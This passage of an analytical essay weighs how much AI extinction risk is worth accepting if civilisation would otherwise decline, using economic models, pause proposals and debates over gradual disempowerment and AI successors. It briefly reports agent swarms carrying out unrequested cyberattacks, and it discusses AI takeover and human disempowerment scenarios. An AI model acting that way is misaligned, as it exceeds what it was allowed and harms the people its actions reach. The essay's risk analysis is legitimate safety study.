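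The paper also estimates how much people should pay to make AI safe if it is coming anyway. With logarithmic utility, removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever. Preventing a certain extinction 100 years after the takeover would be worth 92%. Even removing a 1% risk at the takeover and another 1% risk fifty years later would be worth a quarter of consumption.

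People would make these payments out of an economy growing at 30% a year. At that rate, consumption multiplies by eight in seven years, so people who gave up 87.5% of it would be back at today's level by then. The estimates are a good argument for spending far more on AI safety than the roughly $50 million that Growiec and Prettner cite for 2020. They don't help us decide whether to build AI, because they compare two futures that both have it.

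### Longer lives for people who already exist

When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how much utility extra consumption can add, but extra years of life have no such limit. If AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, the acceptable risk in Jones's model rises from 4.9% to 29% with γ at 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with γ at 3.

The 97% figure comes from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which counts only people who already exist and first compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years, the gap between life expectancy at birth (about 73 years) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he gives them 1,400 years, by assuming that they would have the same risk of dying each year as healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is roughly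 0.07% (1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400). If *x* is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. Each year of waiting costs people a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, but lowers the risk from the launch itself. His formula for the best launch date implies that people should launch as soon as the AI risk is below

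(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* measures how fast the AI risk is falling. The table shows what this gives for several rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Launch at once if the risk is below | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None |
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
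| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

A 97% risk is therefore acceptable only if waiting wouldn't reduce it. If researchers could cut the risk by 10% a year, anyone facing a risk above 19% should wait. The wait should be longest when progress is moderate, because very slow progress isn't worth waiting for, while very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary.

Doubling the quality of life after a successful launch hardly changes these limits. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the limit rises from 18.6% to 18.9%. Even if life before the launch had no value, the limit would be 19.2%, because nearly all the years at stake come after it.

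A discount rate of 3% cuts the acceptable risk from 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are so far away. Bostrom also allows for diminishing returns to extra years, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. With the degree of diminishing returns he takes from health economics, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. On its own, this lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 93%.

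His more detailed models assume that safety research will go fastest just after a superintelligent system is built, when researchers can test it directly. He suggests moving quickly towards that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. A series of failed safety tests would justify a longer pause.

Bostrom's results leave out future generations and possibilities he calls "arcane", such as digital minds with moral status. His 97% refers to everyone dying, so the acceptable chance of losing control of AI would be higher if AI might spare some people. He also says the results don't by themselves support any policy, since nobody controls the date and an attempt to pause could go wrong, for example by driving AI work underground or causing a recession in which people fight over a fixed stock of resources.

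If medicine slowed ageing without superintelligence, it would be reasonable for people to wait longer for safer AI. In one of his examples, people become confident that ageing-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then harm them less than waiting ten years does at current death rates.

### What people want besides a long life

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He thinks it lets Bostrom reply, when critics call the conclusion reckless, that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Other readers similarly complained online that if only existing people count, and only superintelligence can give them enormously long lives, it is hardly surprising that they should gamble almost everything on it. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting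 view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a better view, so its implications are worth knowing.

That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, since nobody has to accept a view to work out its consequences. The more damaging criticism is that the calculation may be wrong even about existing people, because they care about more than how long and how pleasantly they live. Häggström cares about future generations, as many others do. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives but argues that it roughly cancels out, since the old want their grandchildren to be safe and the young want their grandparents to live. That argument doesn't apply to a wish for humanity to continue after everyone alive today has died.

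Suppose that each person values humanity's survival after their death as much as 40 more years of their own life. Not building superintelligence is then worth 80 years, building it and surviving is worth 1,440, and the acceptable risk falls only from 97% to 94%. If superintelligence would add just 20 years to people's lives, the same concern for posterity lowers the acceptable risk from 33% to 20%. That concern therefore has to be much stronger to outweigh a gain of 1,360 years than a gain of 20.

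Some critics also think that AI could produce outcomes worse than death, for instance if a few powerful people used it to dominate everyone else. The medicine that gave people 1,400 good years could also make terrible lives last that long. If half of all failures led to lives as bad as the successes are good, and just as long, the acceptable chance of failure would drop from 97% to 65%.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. This objection is about who should decide, so it would apply even if all of Bostrom's numbers were right. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation would raise the patient's life expectancy. A permanent ban on AI would presumably require the same consent if it meant that people who could have lived much longer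 would die.

### If living standards fall without AI

None of the three papers calculates how much risk would be acceptable if the world without AI were in decline, though Growiec and Prettner mention in a note that ageing populations and diminishing returns to research could push growth below 1.75%. The first row of figures below is from Jones. The other rows are new calculations that use different growth rates in his second model and keep everything else the same.

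| Consumption per person without AI | Acceptable risk, γ almost 1 | Acceptable risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 2% a year | 35% | 4.9% |
| Stays level | 44% | 12% |
| Falls 0.5% a year | 47% | 17% |
| Falls 1% a year | 49% | 27% |

With γ at 2, the acceptable risk becomes more than five times as large if consumption falls by 1% a year. At that rate, consumption halves about every 70 years, and after about 195 years it reaches $5,700, the level at which life has no value under the formula. If the decline stops after a century, at 37% of today's consumption, the acceptable risk still rises to 21%.

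In 2023, Alexander estimated the AI risk at 20%. With γ at 2, that would be far too high if the alternative was 2% annual growth, but acceptable if living standards were certain to fall by more than about 0.7% a year. However, he put the combined chance of death or decline without AI at only 50%. With equal chances of a 1% annual fall and 2% annual growth, the acceptable risk is 16%, so a 20% risk would still be too high to justify building AI.

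This agrees with the break-even formula. If ordinary growth is worth 1, then with γ at 2 a good future with AI (*G*) is worth 1.05 and a declining future is worth 0.77. Not building is better because 0.77 is above the break-even value of decline, 0.68. With γ close to 1, the declining future is worth 0.79, almost the same as before, but *G* rises to 1.54. The choice of γ therefore matters mainly because it changes *G*. When *G* is 1.54, a 20% risk would be worth taking even if civilisation were sure to flourish without AI.

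A shrinking population has a larger effect in this model than falling living standards do, because Jones adds up the welfare of everyone alive in each year. Suppose consumption per person still grows by 2% a year without AI, but the population shrinks by 1% a year, while with AI the population holds steady. With γ at 2, the acceptable risk is 38%. If consumption per person stays level while the population shrinks, roughly the Empty Planet outcome, the acceptable risk is 42%. These figures assume that it is a loss when people are never born. On a person-affecting view it is not, and the acceptable risk goes back to 4.9% or 12%.

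A risk of extinction without AI raises the acceptable AI risk, as a shrinking population does. If engineered plagues had a 25% chance of killing everyone each century and AI would remove that danger, the acceptable AI risk would be 17% even with 2% growth.

Decline matters much less under Growiec and Prettner's starting assumptions. If consumption falls by 1% a year in their main case, instead of growing by 1.75%, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to 0.48%. The increase is small because, under these assumptions, people can be almost perfectly well off on a small fraction of today's income, so becoming poorer does them hardly any harm.

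Suppose that, in Bostrom's simplest model, the quality of life without superintelligence falls by 1% a year. The average of 40 remaining years is then worth about 29 years at today's quality, which raises the acceptable risk from 97% to 98%. If superintelligence would extend the average to only 60 remaining years, the acceptable risk rises from 33% to 52%. Even these changes may be too large, because welfare probably falls more slowly than income, as Venezuela's recent scores suggest.

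A decline that killed people sooner would affect this calculation more than one that made them poorer. If the yearly death rate doubled to 5%, and AI risk was falling by 10% a year, the highest risk worth accepting to launch at once would rise from 19% to 32%.

### A decline that comes later

The declines in these calculations start immediately, but most of the declines that people forecast would start later. Alexander expected his slow troubles to take a few generations, and in the UN's central forecast the world's population doesn't start to fall until the 2080s.

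Almost everyone alive now will be dead within a century, so a decline that starts after that can't make their lives worse. For someone who counts only the welfare of existing people, such a decline adds nothing to the case for AI. That case has to come from ageing and disease, which would kill nearly all of these people even if civilisation flourished for ever.

Jones's model counts people who aren't born yet, but its 2% discount rate gives little weight to people in the distant future. Welfare a century from now counts for about a seventh as much as welfare today, and welfare two centuries from now for about a fiftieth. Suppose consumption without AI grows by 2% a year for 100 years and then falls by 1% a year for ever. With γ at 2, the acceptable risk is 5.3%, only slightly above the 4.9% if growth never ends.

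If we barely discount the future, a distant decline matters a great deal. Jones shows that with γ above 1 and no gain in life expectancy, the acceptable risk then falls towards zero, even if AI would bring infinite consumption. This is because a world that keeps growing at 2% gets close to the ceiling on welfare anyway, and AI would only get it there sooner. But if the world without AI declines for a century and then stays at 37% of today's consumption for ever, welfare there would stay at about 4.3 instead of nearly 7, and the acceptable risk would approach 39%.

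## Could civilisation decline even with advanced AI?

Advanced AI might not prevent decline, although most of the calculations so far have assumed it would. A couple who would have had one child without AI may well still have only one with it, and other troubles might get worse because AI works so well.

### A rich world with few people in it

In *The Fertility Crash Will Make the World a Small Town*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) imagines countries whose populations are a fraction of today's and still shrinking, alongside billions of AI agents. Unlike the economies in Jones's Empty Planet, theirs could keep growing if AI supplied new ideas. Suppose output grows by 3% a year while the population shrinks by 1%. After a century, there are 37% as many people, and output per person is about 52 times as high.

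Cowen expects human work to become relatively better paid, especially awkward physical jobs and those that need charm or persuasion. In the future described in the longer excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *How will AI and the fertility crisis interact?* (2026), streets and shops are emptier, so strangers notice each other and start talking, as they do in small towns. AIs supply most of the information people need, so people try to stand out by their looks and personality, and ordinary social life becomes more like a gala. Cowen doesn't love the thought, but he thinks the people living then may not mind it, since people today fuss over their appearance far more than medieval people could, and few want to go back.

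They might put themselves high on Gallup's ladder, but on the total view there would still be too few of them. In the earlier example, 30 billion lives in decline were worth 0.18 of a flourishing future. If AI raised those lives from 6 to 10 without adding any births, the human future would still be worth only 0.3. Doubling each lifespan as well would raise that to about 0.6. One reader of Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson's blog, suggested that if AI made lifespans practically unlimited, any birth rate above zero would make the population grow.

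### Institutions that no longer need people

Cowen's future is comfortable only if people receive a good part of what the machines produce. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that they will in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to run. Wages have made up around 60% of American output for over a century. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a tyrant needs police officers, who might refuse an order. Cultures also depend on people, since a custom that ruins its community tends to disappear with it.

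If AI could do all this work better and more cheaply, companies that kept human staff would lose out to those that didn't. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to *rentier states*, which live on income from oil or similar sources and so depend less on their people. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

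Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would make citizens dependent on the state just when it no longer relies on them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich or perhaps grow richer, but control a shrinking share of the economy and of public decisions. Their comparison is to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which produce more elaborate art than ever while remaining marginal in the states around them. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even as the economy booms. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

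Whether Cowen or Kulveit and colleagues are right about wages depends on how completely AI can replace people. Having fewer people raises pay if some tasks always need a human, but not if AI can do them all. Both could be right at different times. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before machines take over the last. A few decades of rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that people were safe.

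In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. In these scenarios, all the feedback loops make things worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives, so that trends could branch or reverse.

Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that competitors will displace those who resist. This argument is more convincing for a company, which can go bankrupt within a few years, than for a large country, which can survive giving up some growth for things its citizens want. Jedlička makes a good case that decline isn't inevitable, though he thinks major social conflict could accompany the spread of AI.

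The rentier states also suggest that people can lose influence without living badly. Citizens of several Gulf monarchies have little say in government but live comfortably. However, their rulers still have to worry about revolt, and an automated police force might remove that worry.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the existential danger arises when people permanently lose the ability to challenge and revise what AI systems do, even if they keep formal authority. Most of the earlier calculations valued this outcome at 0, but people might live this way for thousands of years, so it is better treated as another kind of decline.

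### Hanson's remedy, and whose decline it would end

Hanson thinks AI could stop cultural drift, the unchecked spread of harmful customs that he blames for falling fertility. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he is more optimistic if we get broadly human-level AI, or *ems* (copies of particular human brains that run on computers), before our civilisation falls. Most people object to capitalism controlling more of human life, but they seem to mind less if it controls AIs. Competition between companies for profit could then select among AI cultures strongly enough to stop the drift.

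He sees two ways this could fail. People might love AIs so much that they protect them from the market, as they protect each other. Or they might fear AIs so much that they force them to copy human culture, including its drift. He hopes for an attitude somewhere in between.

Hanson's readers objected that the AI cultures that made the most money might be those that did without humans. One added that what helps a competitor can harm everyone, as when nuclear weapons make nations more secure but also make a war that kills everyone more likely. Another doubted that markets could steer AI cultures towards anything in particular, since those cultures would be reshaping the markets at the same time.

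Even if the remedy works for the AIs' cultures, human cultures could keep drifting and the human population could keep falling. Kulveit and colleagues fear nearly the same process that Hanson recommends, because once ideas can spread without humans, a culture that harms people no longer dies out with them.

Hanson is less troubled by this because he considers human-level AIs "literally our descendants" (*AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, Quillette, 2023). He defines genes broadly as whatever codes for our behaviour and that of our descendants, and says that for at least 10,000 years most of this coding has been in culture, not DNA. He argues that we are now training AIs to express and value things like laughter, friendship, art and democracy, and that they will tend to pass these on to the AIs they build. He compares fear of AI to a ban on leaving Earth because people in space might one day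 outnumber those who stayed.

He isn't alone in this. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, reports a Silicon Valley dinner at which, according to one guest, the host marvelled that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically. (People who believe that may have fewer children, which would add to the decline.)

Hanson's argument depends on whether AIs inherit what we value. Even if natural selection favoured AIs, that wouldn't be a moral reason to welcome them. On the total view, an AI's life counts if it goes well or badly for the AI, regardless of its ancestry. Ancestry matters more to someone who wants particular traditions to survive, and that person might prefer an AI that loved Bach to a human who had never heard of him.

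### Could an AI civilisation be worth something without people?

Matthew Barnett, who worried about an indefinite pause, also questions how much would be lost if AIs did kill everyone. Longtermists often say that delaying AI is worth almost any sacrifice because extinction would forfeit a vast future. Barnett replies that they need a reason to think the AIs' future would be worth much less than ours. If an asteroid wiped out complex life, nobody would be left to build anything, but after a takeover the AIs would remain and might settle the galaxies that humans would have settled. He still thinks human extinction would be terrible because eight billion people would die, and he disputes only the far larger loss that longtermists add to those deaths.

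He also compares the takeover to one generation replacing another, since everyone alive today will die anyway and others with different values will run the world. A commenter in a discussion of Hanson's similar views, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on intelligence explosion evidence*, objected that our descendants don't normally have both the power and the desire to exterminate us. That is a strong reason to prefer the usual kind of succession, but it leaves open how good the successors' lives would be.

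If AIs aren't conscious, they may have no welfare at all. Kulveit and colleagues cite Bostrom's phrase "a Disneyland with no children", which describes a civilisation that keeps growing after consciousness has disappeared from it. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett suspects that people dismiss unaligned AIs because they picture a *paperclip maximiser*, an imaginary machine that turns everything into paperclips. He sees little reason to expect only aligned AIs to be conscious.

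Bostrom's largest numbers come from counting digital minds. Someone who counts 10⁵⁴ years of digital life when AI goes well can't value a takeover at 0 on the grounds that machines have no feelings. They could still argue that unaligned AIs would create fewer conscious minds or treat them worse. Barnett thinks the uncertainty goes both ways, since AIs might also be more conscious than we are. Even so, doubt about whether AIs have any welfare is a reason to discount their future somewhat, and we have no comparable doubt about humans.

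Conscious AIs might also have bad lives. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and losing control of them. Mistreatment could happen even in a future that goes well for humans, and would lower *G*, the value of that future. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* holds that we would probably owe such AIs more than we owe human strangers, much as parents owe more to their children, and recommends not building AIs whose moral status is unclear. If Hanson is right to call AIs our children, these obligations are a reason to be careful about creating them.

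Other people simply care about humans. One of Hanson's readers admitted to a strong bias towards living humans, and wanted a very good ethical theory before agreeing that AIs could make up for their extinction. Barnett thinks it is speciesist to prefer the human species as such, and doubts that most people hold this preference strongly. He imagines two futures. In one, everyone lives for a century in utopia and dies painlessly, and then sentient aliens replace them. In the other, everyone lives through two hellish years and dies painfully, and then new humans replace them. He suspects most people would choose the first.

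They probably would, but the century in utopia explains that choice well enough. A better test would give everyone the same life and the same death, and vary only who came next. Many people would then choose humans, and that preference seems no more arbitrary than wanting one's language or family to continue. But Barnett's example is decent evidence that there is a limit to what they would sacrifice for it.

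### Decline on both sides of the comparison

The model used earlier had one good outcome with AI. It now needs two. Let *s* be the chance that human civilisation declines beside AI, given that AI doesn't kill everyone, and suppose for now that this decline is worth *D*, the same as decline without AI:

Building AI = (1 − p)[(1 − s)G + sD]

Not building AI = dD + (1 − e − d)F

Here *p* covers only futures in which everyone dies. Futures in which people survive but lose control now belong to *s*. The table uses Alexander's 2023 figures, with *p* at 20% and *G* and *F* at 1, while *D* ranges from 0 to 1.

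| Chance of decline beside AI (*s*) | Value of building AI | Building is better if (no AI: 50% decline, no extinction) | Building is better if (no AI: 25% decline, 25% extinction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 | *D* is below 0.6 | Always |
| 25% | 0.6 + 0.2D | *D* is below 0.33 | Always |
| 50% | 0.4 + 0.4D | Never | *D* is above 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.2 + 0.6D | Never | *D* is above 0.86 |

With *s* at 25% and no extinction, decline contributes 0.2*D* to the value of building AI and 0.5*D* to the value of not building it. These terms partly cancel, so misjudging *D* by 0.5 changes the comparison by 0.15 instead of 0.25. With *s* at 62.5%, they cancel completely, and not building is better by 0.2 whatever life in decline is worth. This doesn't help the case for AI in this column, because a higher *s* also makes building AI less likely to lead to flourishing.

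In the last column, a higher *D* can favour building AI. With *s* at 50%, people have a 40% chance of living in decline if they build AI and a 25% chance if they don't, while extinction is slightly more likely without AI. Someone who thinks lives in a declining society are good therefore has a reason to build AI.

Decline with AI and decline without it needn't be equally good. Decline with AI could be worth much more than *D* if it resembles Cowen's small towns, or much less if AIs price people out of food and land. On the total view's figures, with decline worth 0.18 without AI and 0.3 with it, *s* at 25% and no extinction, building AI is worth 0.66 and not building it is worth 0.59. If AI were certain to avoid decline, the difference would be 0.21 instead of 0.07.

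Barnett's argument adds the AIs' welfare. On the total view, this counts in every future where people build AI, including those where humans die out but the AIs survive. Suppose it averages *A* across all the futures where people build AI, on a scale where a flourishing human future is worth 1. With *s* at 25% and no extinction without AI, building AI is worth 0.6 + 0.2*D* + *A*. If *A* is 0.3, building is better even if decline is as good as flourishing. If *A* is −0.1, not building is better as long as life in decline is worth anything. Since AIs could far outnumber humans, *A* could easily be much further from zero than in these examples, in either direction.

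## Is AI the best way to avoid decline?

Even if civilisation would decline without advanced AI, it doesn't follow that people should build it as soon as they can. They could build it a few years later, once they know more about making it safe. They could also work on the causes of decline directly, for example by supporting parents or guarding against engineered plagues.

### What a short delay costs

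If Alexander's 50% chance of death or decline is spread evenly over a century, two years of it come to about 1.4%. Suppose people wait two years and then build AI at a lower risk, and that a good future with AI, *G*, is worth 1. Waiting is then worth

(1 − q)(1 − p + c) + qB

where *q* is the chance of falling into the bad state before AI arrives, *B* is the value of that state, and *c* is the amount by which waiting cuts the AI risk. Building at once is worth 1 − p, so waiting is better if

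c > q(1 − p − B) / (1 − q)

If *p* is 20% and the bad state is worth 0, a two-year delay is worthwhile when it cuts the AI risk by more than about 1.1 percentage points. If the bad state is worth 0.6, the threshold falls to about 0.3 points. These thresholds are calculated here from Alexander's percentages, and the table gives them for other delays.

| Delay | Chance of the bad state first | Cut needed if that state is worth 0 | Cut needed if it is worth 0.6 |
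|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.05% | 0.04 points | 0.01 points |
| 5 months | 0.3% | 0.2 points | 0.06 points |
| 2 years | 1.4% | 1.1 points | 0.3 points |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 5.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 50 years | 29% | More than the whole 20 points | 8.3 points |

If the bad state is worth nothing, delaying AI by more than about 32 years can't be worthwhile, even if the delay makes AI perfectly safe. If it is worth 0.6, a 50-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the AI risk from 20% to below about 12%.

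Spreading the 50% evenly probably overstates the danger of a short delay, because Alexander expects the slow troubles to take a few generations. Suppose the only danger in the next few years is an engineered plague, with a 25% chance of extinction spread over the century. A two-year delay then has to cut the AI risk by only about 0.5 percentage points to offset the risk of plague. The value of life in a declining society doesn't affect this calculation, because nobody would be living in one by the time the delay ended.

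The calculation also leaves out people who die during the delay from diseases that AI might have cured. On person-affecting views, these deaths are the main harm of waiting, which is why Bostrom's calculation of the best launch date focuses on them.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that each year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point. He started from a 50% risk in 2022 and assumed steady progress over about 50 years. At that rate, two years of research would cut the risk by two points, which is enough to justify the wait even if the bad state is worth nothing. If the rate held, someone who starts from a 20% risk should wait twenty years until the risk is gone, because waiting is worth 0.87 and building at once is worth 0.8.

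His one point a year is only a guess, and a delay could make AI more dangerous. Computer chips would keep improving during a pause, so more organisations could afford to build powerful AI when the pause ended, and its abilities might jump. If only the more careful developers paused, less careful ones could take the lead. In either case *c* could be negative, and then a delay is worthwhile only if people would be better off in the bad state than they could expect to be if AI were built.

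### The slowdown that AI companies propose

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

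Amodei doesn't say how many percentage points he means by "greatly", but it is presumably more than 1.1. If so, a two-year slowdown is worthwhile on Alexander's figures, whatever life in decline is worth. People who disagree with Amodei about the slowdown therefore have little reason to argue about decline. They should argue about whether researchers would use the time well and whether everyone would slow down together.

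The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX backed Dario Amodei's call to slow the AI race, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

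In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws to slow AI down, including a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* that Anthropic had adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the training delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. This is some evidence that a company can make use of extra time, though nobody knows how much those fixes lowered the risk of a catastrophe.

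The resulting delays are short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, which is close to what advanced AI means here. His median estimate is that the longer waiting period would postpone such AI by 3.5 to 5 months, and a 14-day period by about four weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. He estimates that the six-week postponement of training delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though he suspects this estimate is slightly too low.

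A five-month delay has to cut the AI risk by only about 0.2 points to be worthwhile, even if the bad state is worth nothing. Someone very worried about decline can therefore support Amodei's proposals without much hesitation, but may reasonably hesitate over a halt lasting decades.

### A pause that never ends

Barnett argued in 2023 that a temporary pause on AI could become permanent. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI in a way that delayed it by more than ten years, with no fixed date for lifting the restrictions. Governments could ban it outright, as they banned nuclear tests above ground. They could also keep extending a short pause, and he pointed out that Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out. Or regulators could make the rules so strict that hardly anyone could comply. He thought governments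 would probably extend a pause by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe.

The possibility that a pause becomes permanent can matter far more than the planned delay. Suppose a two-year pause has a 10% chance of turning into a permanent halt. If the bad state is worth nothing, a permanent halt is worth 0.5 on Alexander's figures, compared with 0.8 for building AI at once. To be better than building at once, the pause then has to cut the AI risk by about 4.5 percentage points, instead of 1.1 with no chance of permanence. At a 30% chance of permanence, it has to cut the risk by about 14 points, and above 38% no cut is large enough.

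If the bad state is worth 0.6, a permanent halt is worth 0.8, the same as building AI at once. The chance that the pause becomes permanent then makes no difference, and a cut of 0.3 points is still enough. So people who agree about the risk from AI and expect pauses to become permanent can still reach opposite conclusions about a short pause if they disagree about what life in a declining society is worth.

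Barnett also thinks that a halt lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, and so do methods of training AI. He estimated that about $1 million of computing at 2023 prices should eventually be enough to train human-level AI. Every country would have to enforce the ban, because any country that broke it could become enormously rich. He worries that the distrust and corruption such a regime caused would outlast it, just as communist rule still affects politics in eastern Germany.

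If a police state lowered *F*, the value of a good future without AI, from 1 to 0.7, a permanent halt would be worth 0.65 even if the bad state were valued at 0.6. People would then again have a reason to fear that a pause might become permanent.

Alexander wasn't sure that a long halt would need a police state. He noted that California has nearly banned new houses without becoming a police state, by making them very difficult to build. Barnett replied that a housing ban can have exceptions, but that a ban on AI in the United States achieves little if someone can train AI in Switzerland. He also thought Alexander was inconsistent in taking rising totalitarianism and social collapse seriously while dismissing a global ban on AI, since the two forecasts seemed about equally crazy. Alexander granted that strict rules might slow AI for decades.

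Elmore told Alexander that she and the campaign group PauseAI mostly want a pause long enough for alignment research to succeed or for governments to set up effective regulation. If alignment turns out to be impossible, the pause would at least keep people alive.

Her last reason adds the possibility, left out of the earlier calculation, that a long pause could reveal that AI should never be built. Suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment is impossible and AI would certainly kill everyone. If alignment is possible, the AI risk is about 11%, so the overall risk is still 20%. Suppose also that a ten-year pause would show whether alignment is possible but wouldn't otherwise make AI safer. People would then build AI if alignment is possible and never build it otherwise. With the bad state valued at 0, the pause is worth 0.796, just below the 0.8 for building at once. With the bad state valued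 at 0.6, the pause is worth 0.86. The value of decline matters more here than in a two-year delay because this plan accepts a higher chance of decline to avoid extinction.

Ten years of research might not settle the matter, of course. People could spend decades unsure whether alignment was impossible or merely difficult.

Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI is infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that people can make it safe. Lifland doubts that a year or two is enough to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence. He thinks this requires many years of slowdown, and since America's lead over China is much shorter, the two countries would probably have to agree on it. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to give them time to negotiate. *Dario Amodei quantifies how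 much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day waiting period to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop.

None of the three bases his argument on what would happen to civilisation without AI. They disagree mainly about how fast AI will become safer and whether rivals can cooperate. If Lifland is right about how fast AI will become safer, the relevant figures are those for ten years or more. A long slowdown would then be much easier to justify if people can live decently in the meantime.

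### Stopping short of superintelligence

People might also build AI only up to a certain level. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI published an essay in November that proposed limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as confidence in safety grew. OpenAI argued that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. It also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future.

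Limited AI might prevent some kinds of decline. An AI that was merely a good research assistant could supply some of the ideas that a shrinking population would lack, though it wouldn't necessarily lead anyone to have more children.

Suppose limited AI carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and halves the chance of decline from 50% to 25%, with no chance of extinction otherwise. It is then worth about 0.71 + 0.24D. Going all the way is worth 0.8, and building nothing is worth 0.5 + 0.5D. Limited AI is the best of the three if *D* is between about 0.37 and 0.81. With only the other two options, the choice changed at 0.6. Someone who puts *D* at 0.5 would therefore go all the way if the only alternative was no AI, but would choose limited AI if it was available. (These figures assume that people would really stop at the limit.)

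### Treating the causes of decline

Some remedies for decline don't involve AI. They change different parts of the comparison, and most require people other than those who work on AI.

| Remedy | What it changes | Does it compete with work on AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Support for parents | Lowers *d* if fertility returns to replacement. Otherwise raises *D* and allows more time for recovery | For public money, but hardly at all for people |
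| Defences against engineered plagues | Lower *e* and the chance of collapse | For some of the same donors and policy experts |
| Steering or diversifying culture | Lowers *d* or raises the chance of recovery | Very little |
| Preparing to rebuild after a collapse | Raises the chance of recovery, and so *D* | Very little |

**Support for parents.** Governments have spent heavily on support for parents, with disappointing results. In 2016 Poland began paying families 500 zloty a month for each child after the first, and for the first child too in poor families. The scheme cost more than 1% of national output. Fertility rose from 1.29 births per woman in 2015 to 1.45 in 2017, but had fallen to about 1.1 by 2024, even though the government had extended and then increased the payments. Some couples may simply have had children earlier than they otherwise would have. South Korea has spent well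 over $200 billion since 2006 on trying to raise its birth rate, but its fertility rate fell from about 1.1 to 0.75 by 2024.

The money may still have had some effect, since fertility might have fallen further without it. The schemes may also have been too small. Even a generous allowance makes up for only part of the money, time and earnings that parents give up to raise a child, and where housing is scarce, some of the allowance will go on higher rents. But no government has yet shown that it can bring fertility from well below replacement back up to that level and keep it there.

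A smaller rise would still be valuable if it lasted. In Geruso and Spears's projections, there are about ten billion more births if fertility settles at 1.8 births per woman instead of 1.66, a difference slightly smaller than Poland's temporary rise. That would also leave another 150 years for something else to reverse the decline. In the earlier example with 100 billion flourishing lives, the extra births would raise *D* from 0.18 to about 0.24 on the total view.

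Waiting until the population has fallen may also make the problem harder to solve. As fewer people have young children, fewer voters have a personal reason to support schools, family housing or parental leave, and having children may come to seem less normal.

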